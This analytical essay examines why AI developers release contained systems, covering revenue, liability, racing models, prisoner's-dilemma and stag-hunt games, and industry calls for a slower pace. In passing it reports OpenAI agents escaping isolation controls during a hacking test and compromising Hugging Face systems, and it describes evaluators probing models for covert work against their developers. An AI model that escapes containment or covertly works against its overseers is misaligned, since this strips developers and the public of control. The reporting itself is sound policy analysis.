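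Such laws can still influence a release indirectly, because a developer that has publicly promised not to deploy a model under certain conditions now risks a penalty if it breaks that promise. But the developer decides what to promise, and the fines are small compared with the revenue from a successful model.

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives the government no power over a release.

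It has, however, added to the pressure for outside inspection. That pressure had grown since July, when OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access".

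OpenAI announced the first four organizations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models, including some unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
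- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

Critics think this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. These limits matter because employees can tell an assessor what to look for, as an employee apparently did for OpenAI's director in the Indian case. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees,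 that no industry standard exists yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

The agreements give the assessors access and a chance to publish, and neither account mentions a right to stop a launch. Their findings could still delay one. In September OpenAI published principles for outside audits, and the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026) that the findings may directly affect a model's safety case. If a model cannot advance without a convincing safety case, an assessor who finds a flaw in the case could delay the model, though OpenAI would still decide whether the flaw was serious.

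California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and he blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. No court has yet tested these accusations. A judgment against OpenAI might change how the company handles its next model, but a lawsuit is a slow way to stop a particular release.

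### Investors, cloud partners and governments

Someone could object that the developer's executives are only nominally in charge, because investors pay for the models, cloud companies own many of the machines they run on, and governments can ban a release. On this view, studying the developer's internal committees would not show who controls release.

The dismissal of Sam Altman by OpenAI's board in November 2023 is good evidence that a board's legal power can be of little use when the company's main investor and employees oppose it. Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The dispute was not about whether to release a particular model, but any later director who considers overruling a launch will know how it ended.

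Cloud partners can have more direct power, as the test in India showed. They can release a model themselves if they have a copy, and in principle they can refuse to run one. But they have little reason to refuse, because they earn more when more people use the models on their machines. Investors usually want customers too. An investor might press for caution if a disaster threatened the value of its shares, but nobody has made investors responsible for judging when that point has come.

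The commercial argument depends more on which way these outsiders push than on how much power they have. If Microsoft pushes OpenAI to release a model early, containment still ends because people with authority chose to end it for commercial reasons. The premise needs only a small correction, which is that developers share the power with the companies that finance and host them. Larkfield's directors would be in the same position if their largest shareholder threatened to replace them unless they started selling access to the enzyme system.

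Unlike the company, a government doesn't depend on sales of the model, so it could refuse a release for the public's sake. A law that required a licence before every release would give the government the final decision and undermine the first premise. The EU comes closest to this with its power to order a model off the market. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment, which would go further than what the United States has now. But a government that only evaluates models would still leave the release decision to the company.

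## Why containment costs its owner money

According to the commercial argument, a developer has a reason to release a contained system because containment costs it revenue. How much revenue depends on what customers want done, since some services need very little access to the world and others are impossible without it.

### What each kind of access is worth

Suppose an online shop's checkout page stops working, and the shopkeeper asks an AI model for help. A model that can only exchange text will list the usual causes, and she will have to check them one by one. Each further kind of access lets the model do some of this work for her.

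- Current information: by searching the web, the model finds out that the shop's payment provider changed its software that afternoon. It could not have learned this in training.
- Running code: the model writes a repair, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Otherwise the shopkeeper has to run every attempt herself and report what happened.
- Files and accounts: the model reads the shop's own code and records, so it no longer depends on her description of the fault.
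- Action without approval at each step: the model installs the repair and checks the next few orders while she sleeps.

The developer gives up a different amount of containment for each of these abilities. Code can run in a sandbox with no network connection, so letting the model run it gives up little containment. A web search sends requests to other people's computers. Access to the shop's accounts lets the model change things that the developer doesn't control, and if nobody approves each step, nobody can catch a bad one before it takes effect.

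Requiring human approval also means paying people to give it. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that a machine able to do a job almost as well as a person may cost less than the person's salary. They cited a report by the US Air Force's chief scientist, who thought reducing the need for manpower offered the greatest potential savings. If someone must supervise the system throughout, its owner saves only part of a salary.

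### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems able to act will outsell systems that only advise, and will also be more intelligent. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who expected advanced AI to resemble Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky called such a system a tool. Tools and agents both work out which action would best serve a goal, but a tool only describes the action, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always keep choosing an action separate from carrying it out, and so have a system that was extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

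Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can't save more time than that step takes. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. As the software gets faster, the supervisor causes a larger share of the remaining delay, so the owner gains more by removing her.

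People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and had the computer check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Amdahl's law also implies that Larkfield would gain little from speed. If a chemist spends one day reading an enzyme design and the laboratory then needs 90 days to make and test it, skipping the chemist's review saves one day in 91. The same holds wherever slow physical work follows the advice.

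The argument about intelligence is that an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern expects it to be better, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose Larkfield wants to find the temperature at which an enzyme stops working, to within 1% of the possible range. It would need something like a hundred measurements at random temperatures, but only seven if a system picks each temperature to halve the remaining range. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, a program that reached professional strength at Go by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman only after playing against itself.

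But AlphaGo played those games inside its developer's computers. A developer can let a system choose its own training examples, or decide how long to think about a problem, without giving it customers or an internet connection. A reader of the essay who had worked in high-frequency trading made much the same objection, adding that trading programs are among the most autonomous systems in use, yet their owners tightly restrict which actions they can take. Gwern's argument about intelligence therefore gives developers a strong reason to build agents, but it gives them a reason to end containment only where the system must learn from the outside world, for instance by searching the live internet or running physical experiments.

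Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". He also lists a contrary view from Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that tools confined to narrow fields would win economically despite the advantages of agency. Sales figures now allow a partial test of these two views.

### What customers have paid for

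Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October for its first public sale of shares. OpenAI has also filed one, but confidentially.

Anthropic sells two main agents. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, describes what they can reach. Claude Code plans, writes, tests and debugs software across a customer's codebase. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic introduced as a preview in January 2026, reads a customer's files, navigates their applications and carries out multi-step tasks.

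Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. US rules require an audit of a prospectus's full-year accounts but not its interim ones, so the 2026 figures are presumably unaudited. The growth coincided with the arrival of the agents, but the underlying models also became much more capable over the same period, and customers might have paid more for better chat.

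In February 2026 Anthropic put its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue projected over a full year, at $14 billion. According to Mentat's *Claude Code*, a page on a small news-digest site, the same announcement put Claude Code above $2.5 billion, or about 18% of the total. Both are unaudited company figures. Many customers also use Anthropic's API to build their own agents, so agents must have earned more than 18%, but Anthropic has not published a total for them.

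Agents also earn more because most of Anthropic's revenue depends on use. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* explains that agents take more steps and consume more tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure use. A customer who asks one question pays for one answer, but if she has an agent repair her checkout page, she pays for every file it reads and every attempt it makes.

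The evidence for agents outside programming is weaker. Rijo reports that users of Claude's business version who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Some of them presumably use Cowork, so access to files and applications doesn't guarantee large sales. Anthropic says that customers adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same point after launch, but fast adoption doesn't necessarily bring in much revenue. In September the company began merging Cowork with its chat application, which will make the two harder to compare. Growth may not last among programmers either. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation.

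When a developer holds back a product customers want, most of the revenue it loses would have been profit. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, or 66 cents after also paying for marketing and partners' fees. The developer must still pay for its computers while it holds the product back. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that by the end of September Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Sales also depend mostly on new models. Those less than six months old brought in over 80% of a recent quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

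These figures overstate the cost of holding back a single model, though. Some customers who can't buy the newest model will keep paying for the previous one. Anthropic also says that demand exceeds its computing capacity, so it could use the machines that would have run the withheld model to serve customers of its other models. The cost of containment is what release would earn minus what the developer can earn from its next best option.

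Instead of selling a model, a developer can use it internally. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that since April 2026 the company's monthly use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, has been worth more than its monthly spending on staff, excluding share-based pay. Customer prices are a generous measure, since Anthropic doesn't pay them. Still, a developer can evidently get a great deal from a model it doesn't sell. But Anthropic's staff use Claude to write code, run experiments and generate training data, and the model needs tools for that work, so internal use is a partial release.

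### When release pays

A developer that considers only money will release a system when

B > k × p × H

Here B is the developer's private gain from release compared with its best alternative, p is the chance that release causes a disaster, and H is the total loss the disaster would cause to everyone. The developer bears only a share, k, of that loss, through damages, fines, lost customers and a lower share price.

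The following numbers are invented. Larkfield would gain $200 million by releasing its enzyme system, and its users would gain another $300 million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses the system to cause a disaster, which would cost $1 trillion. Larkfield would bear 5% of that, or $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million. This is less than the $200 million it would gain, so it releases the system. But the expected harm to everyone is $1 billion, twice the total gain of $500 million.

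Larkfield's directors can make this choice without being reckless or misinformed. With the same gains and losses, release does more harm than good whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 2,000, but the company loses money only when it exceeds 1 in 250. If the chance is between those figures, a well-informed company that follows its own interest will release a system that should have stayed contained.

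A larger k would make Larkfield more careful. At 20%, it would expect to lose exactly what it gains. But making the company pay for all the harm would go too far, because it doesn't collect its users' $300 million. If the expected harm were $400 million, release would be worthwhile overall, but a company that bore all of it would refuse. The company's interest matches everyone's when it bears 40% of the harm, because it also receives 40% of the gain.

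Legal liability can raise k only as far as the company can pay. If Larkfield is worth $50 billion, it can lose at most that much, or 5% of the harm from a trillion-dollar disaster, whatever a court awards. A startup worth $1 billion would bear at most 0.1% of the harm, an expected loss of $1 million. A very large company has more reason to be careful. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion, so its shareholders could lose far more than 5% of the harm even if the victims received nothing.

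Insurance can raise or lower k. Suppose Larkfield already has a fixed-price policy that would pay $40 billion of its $50 billion loss. Its own share falls to 1%, and release becomes even more attractive. An insurer that assesses each release and sets the premium accordingly has the opposite effect. If the law made Larkfield liable for 30% of the harm and required it to insure that full liability, a fair premium would be $300 million, and the company would keep the system contained. Without the insurance requirement, 30% liability would change nothing, because the company has only $50 billion to lose.

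Such insurance may not exist. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. If governments required full cover anyway, they could in effect ban the most dangerous systems. Insurance is useless in the worst outcome. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the company's shares with its bonds and observes that both will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Executives would die too, which gives them a reason for caution that the formula leaves out.

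The formula also omits any concern for outsiders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. A board that took this duty seriously would act as though k were higher. But the law does not specify how much weight outsiders should get, and Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

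Finally, the developer has to estimate p. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic concedes it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will recognize every capability it ought to restrict. Larkfield's directors would refuse to release their system if they knew the chance of disaster was 1 in 100, since they would then expect to lose $500 million, but they would release it if they wrongly believed the chance was 1 in 1,000.

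### How a contained system can earn

The best objection to the revenue premise is that contained systems can also make money. If they earn nearly as much as released ones, B is small and even a modest k is enough to keep a system contained.

The strictest version is the forum proposal to keep an AI in a sandbox and sell what it makes. The suggested products were detailed three-dimensional landscapes with plants and animals, and board games that AI players would develop by competing with one another. The owner could wipe the system's memory as often as necessary and limit its speed. Another participant doubted that an AI trained without any reference to people would make things people want, and suspected that it could infer from its other data that people exist.

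This plan keeps most of the containment and perhaps a small part of the value. It suits goods that are the same for every buyer, but it can't repair one shopkeeper's checkout page or tell her what changed that afternoon. The plan is only as safe as the inspection of what leaves the sandbox. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can confirm that a timetable has no clashes, even one that was hard to draw up, and a computer can verify a suitably written mathematical proof. But a large game may hide a malicious program among a million lines of code. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare inspecting inventions beyond human ability to working out a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to trick the inspector.

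Narrow scientific models keep much more of their value in their own fields when contained. Gwern describes one trained on chemical structures, each labelled by whether it had turned out to be a useful drug. The model picks out promising new chemicals, and doctors run the trials. It needs no web access or customer accounts, and human review adds little delay because the trials take far longer than reading its answers. The owner must still be careful about who uses it, because a model that can recognize a promising drug may also help someone find a poison. It also can't read new research or plan the next experiment. A buyer who wants that help may prefer an application built on a general model, such as Anthropic's Claude Science.

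A company that sells access to a model through its own servers keeps nearly all of the model's commercial value. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while keeping Claude's weights to itself. But an agent on Anthropic's servers can change files and send messages in a customer's systems. Anthropic has contained the weights and, to some extent, limited who can use the model, while giving the model wide access to everything else.

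Anthropic's control over its users is also incomplete. According to NDTV Profit, the company has warned that people may get around its automated filters and monitoring, that staff may disable them by accident, and that identity checks vary with how customers buy access. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who were violating its terms of service supplied 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue. Many of them were probably rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers, not people planning attacks, but stricter enforcement would still cost Anthropic some of that revenue.

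A developer can tighten server access by selling its riskiest capabilities only to customers it has vetted. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has trusted access programs of this kind. The developer loses sales to everyone else, but the remaining customers may be those who would pay most, such as large firms that want to find weaknesses in their own software. Lost revenue is therefore a weak reason to publish a model's weights, but a much stronger reason to connect the model to customers' files, accounts and networks, because vetted customers want those connections as much as anyone.

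## How competition shortens the wait

A developer with no rivals loses sales while it tests a contained system, but most of its customers will still be there when it finishes. A developer with rivals may lose those customers to them, which, according to the commercial argument, makes waiting much more expensive. Suppose a company called Merrow is building its own enzyme designer. The directors of Larkfield and Merrow now each have to guess what the other company will do.

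### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe this pressure in a short mathematical model. A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
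3. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, because nobody else finishes. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

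All the risk in this model comes from competition. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, since precautions would only slow it down. The teams also can't push the harm onto outsiders, as a company could under the owner's decision rule.

How much risk teams take depends partly on what they know. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it also loses ε/n, because it might have won anyway and now runs an extra risk of disaster if it does. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

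With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the equilibrium safety level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one in two. Both teams would prefer to stay at 0.9, where each has an expected payoff of 0.45 instead of 0.25. But at 0.9, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.009 and loses only 0.005, so both teams do it.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader therefore takes few precautions when a rival is close behind.

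Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The total chance of disaster is:

- Nobody knows any capability: 1 − μ/(en) if μ is below en, and otherwise 0.
- Each team knows its own: 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1, and otherwise (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n).
- Everyone knows everything: 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e. Otherwise, add (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) to that figure.

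With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a larger μ, because cutting corners then helps a team less. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

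The teams are safest when they know nothing, because a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut precautions. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The two results are compatible, since a team that races may take fewer risks if it can't see how close its rival is, but a team that has agreed to slow down needs to see whether its rival has done the same.

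### From the race to a release decision

For containment, s can represent the testing and restriction that a developer completes before release. The fit is loose because one team takes the whole prize in the model, whereas Larkfield and Merrow could both sell enzyme designs for years. The model's teams also choose only once, while developers release new AI models every few months.

However, conditions in the AI industry resemble those that make the race dangerous. Developers can compare their rivals' models with their own as soon as they are released, and the leaders are close together. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

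*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some experimental evidence. In its game, people chose between safe and unsafe development at three levels of private risk. The finding in the title agrees with the model's prediction that weak teams take the most risk. But the players had no lawyers, customers or shareholders to answer to, so the experiment is better evidence about people's temptation to take risks than about how companies behave.

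A race also makes the other routes out of containment more likely. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that hurried teams find it harder to secure their systems against unauthorized or accidental deployment. If Larkfield skips a security review to catch up with Merrow and a contractor then steals the weights, containment ends by theft, but competition is partly responsible. The premise about competition could therefore be true even if voluntary release is not the most common route.

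### Two games about waiting

Whether Larkfield and Merrow could agree to wait depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement. In the following game, each company either keeps its system contained for another year or releases it now. Larkfield's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Merrow waits | Merrow releases |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield waits | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| Larkfield releases | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

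Larkfield and Merrow face a prisoner's dilemma. If Merrow waits, Larkfield gets 10 by releasing and 8 by waiting. If Merrow releases, Larkfield gets 5 by releasing and 3 by waiting. Releasing is better by 2 either way, so both companies release and get 5, although each would have got 8 if both had waited.

Two of the numbers could be different. Customers might distrust a hasty product, so a lone release would earn 8 instead of 10. A year of joint testing might also make the whole market worth more, so if both waited, each would earn 10.

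| | Merrow waits | Merrow releases |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield waits | 10, 10 | 3, 8 |
| Larkfield releases | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |

Larkfield now does better by 2 if it makes the same choice as Merrow, whether that is to wait or to release. Economists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but each may run off after a hare. Larkfield should wait if it thinks Merrow is more than 50% likely to wait.

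A promise can be enough in the stag hunt. If Merrow promises to wait and Larkfield believes it, Larkfield does best by waiting too, and the same holds for Merrow. Neither needs a contract or an inspector. In the prisoner's dilemma, Larkfield would earn more by releasing even if it believed Merrow's promise completely. Only a change in the payoffs would help. With a fine of 3 for releasing early, for example, a lone release would earn 7, which is less than the 8 from waiting.

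Even in the stag hunt, a promise to wait has to be believable. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player who intends to defect in such a game would also like the other to cooperate. Even if Merrow plans to release, it has a reason to promise restraint, because it gets 8 if Larkfield waits and only 5 if Larkfield releases too. Trust is also harder with more players. If Larkfield has four rivals and each is 80% likely to wait, the chance that all of them wait is 41%.

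The prisoner's dilemma is easier to escape if the companies expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company waits until the other breaks the agreement, and never waits again after that. A company that breaks the agreement gains 2 at once and loses 3 in every later round, so the agreement holds if there is at least a 40% chance of another round each time. This works only for conduct that rivals can observe. Merrow would notice if Larkfield launched a product, but it might never learn that Larkfield's engineers were using the system internally. The prospect of later losses also won't deter a company that thinks the next release will decide the whole race.

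Danger can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but only if the companies expect to suffer the harm themselves. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma any release, by either company or both, exposes each of them to an expected loss of 3. A lone release now earns 7, so Larkfield prefers to wait if Merrow waits. If Merrow releases, Larkfield gets 2 by releasing too and 0 by holding back. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh find that low risk allows perpetual racing and high risk rules it out.

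### What rivals have changed so far

Google's response to ChatGPT is a clear case of a rival changing a release decision. Google had presented a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting that December, Google's leaders said the company had more reputation to lose than a startup and had to move more carefully.

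In January 2023 the *New York Times* reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a "green lane" to speed up its fairness and ethics reviews. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February and opened it to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March. The newspaper later reported that two reviewers had recommended against the release and that Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation group, had changed their document to remove that recommendation and play down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document.

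Google had a working chatbot and a reason to withhold it, but it changed its policy within weeks of OpenAI launching ChatGPT. Competitive pressure is the obvious explanation, but the launch also showed that millions of people would tolerate a chatbot that made things up, so Google may have concluded that the risk to its reputation was smaller than it had thought. The feared harms were mostly false or offensive answers, so the case shows that competition can shorten the wait for a fairly harmless product, but not what Google would have done with a system it thought could kill people.

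In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days instead of months to evaluate new models. Its sources, people familiar with the testing, blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months, while some testers of o3, a newer and more capable model, had less than a week. OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

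Automation can save time, since a computer can run ten thousand test questions overnight. It helps less when an expert has to explore an unfamiliar model and think of new ways to misuse it. So the number of days is an imperfect measure of how careful the testing was. The sources were also anonymous, and some may have had grievances. Still, the two sides seem to have agreed that testing had become much shorter, and disagreed about why and whether it mattered.

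### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a field if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

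Two companies that both followed this clause couldn't push each other's standards down, because each would have to keep its standards above the other's. A third company without such a rule could lower its standards first, and the other two could then lower theirs nearly as far. The clause is partly sensible, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from Merrow's model, Larkfield prevents little harm by refusing to give the same help. But Larkfield also gains customers by relaxing its standards, so it has an incentive to conclude that Merrow's model already provides that help.

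In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. By 2025 the policy had an exception similar to OpenAI's. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act.

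Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed the unilateral pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The new rule resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team takes precautions in proportion to its lead when all capabilities are known.

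The change to Anthropic's pledge is stronger evidence about dangerous systems than Google's chatbot is, because the pledge concerned models that Anthropic would have considered too dangerous for its safeguards. However, a policy only describes what a company would do. A developer may still pause without having promised to, and Anthropic did later delay training a model unilaterally. The change shows that Anthropic no longer wanted to commit itself to acting alone, as expected in either of the two games, since a company that waits while its rival releases gets a payoff of only 3.

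### Pressure to be careful

Competition can also reward caution. In February 2023 Google advertised Bard with a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Part of that fall probably reflected fear that Microsoft was ahead in AI search, so investors may have been punishing Google for slowness as well as the error.

Regulators can do more lasting damage. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, but OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy notices and age checks. The robotaxi company Cruise fared much worse. California suspended its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year after spending more than $10 billion on it, while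 Cruise's rival Waymo kept operating.

Cruise's failure was easy to see and to trace to one company, in an industry where the state issues permits. But if someone uses a chatbot to plan a crime, the victims may never find out which model was used. Such penalties therefore deter careless releases best when the harm is visible and quick, and least when a disaster is rare or has many possible causes.

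Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes competition for staff as another pressure for safety. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

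Amodei's account of this mechanism describes his own company, but it is plausible, since a few hundred researchers can choose among employers who badly want them. The mechanism favours practices that companies can copy without much sacrifice. For example, a company can publish a risk report to please recruits without giving up a launch. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

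### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for slowing development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories explain that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

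More than 1,200 people had signed the statement within a day or so. The signatories listed by Fortune (2026) include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz uses staff totals from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. Little can be inferred from these low percentages about the remaining employees, many of whom may never have considered signing. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

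On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. The first of his three steps was Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. The other two, which he left to joint action, were coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that coordination would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

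Sam Altman agreed the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the "right path forward", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. In July he had proposed an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September.

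Most of these statements concern how fast companies develop models, not how long they contain them. Elon Musk, who also supported Amodei, made this distinction. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's approach would lengthen containment directly, while Amodei's would do so indirectly by giving developers more time to test and making it less likely that a rival overtakes them during testing.

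### Which game are the developers playing?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) interprets the employees' statement as describing a prisoner's dilemma, but the fact that no company can risk slowing down alone is equally consistent with a stag hunt. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a company would do if it were certain that all its rivals were waiting.

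A company's public support for a slowdown doesn't settle whether it would wait. In the prisoner's dilemma, Larkfield wants Merrow to wait, and would sign a letter in favour of waiting. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that a promise to admit evaluators is credible because keeping it costs a company money and reduces its secrecy, whereas common standards and speed limits would bind competitors as well. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is harsher and observes that Amodei's worries hadn't led him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

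Amodei has asked for remedies that fit a prisoner's dilemma, or at least an industry in which some companies face one. He wants regulation because it reaches companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. In November he added that authorities should be able to stop both the release and the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

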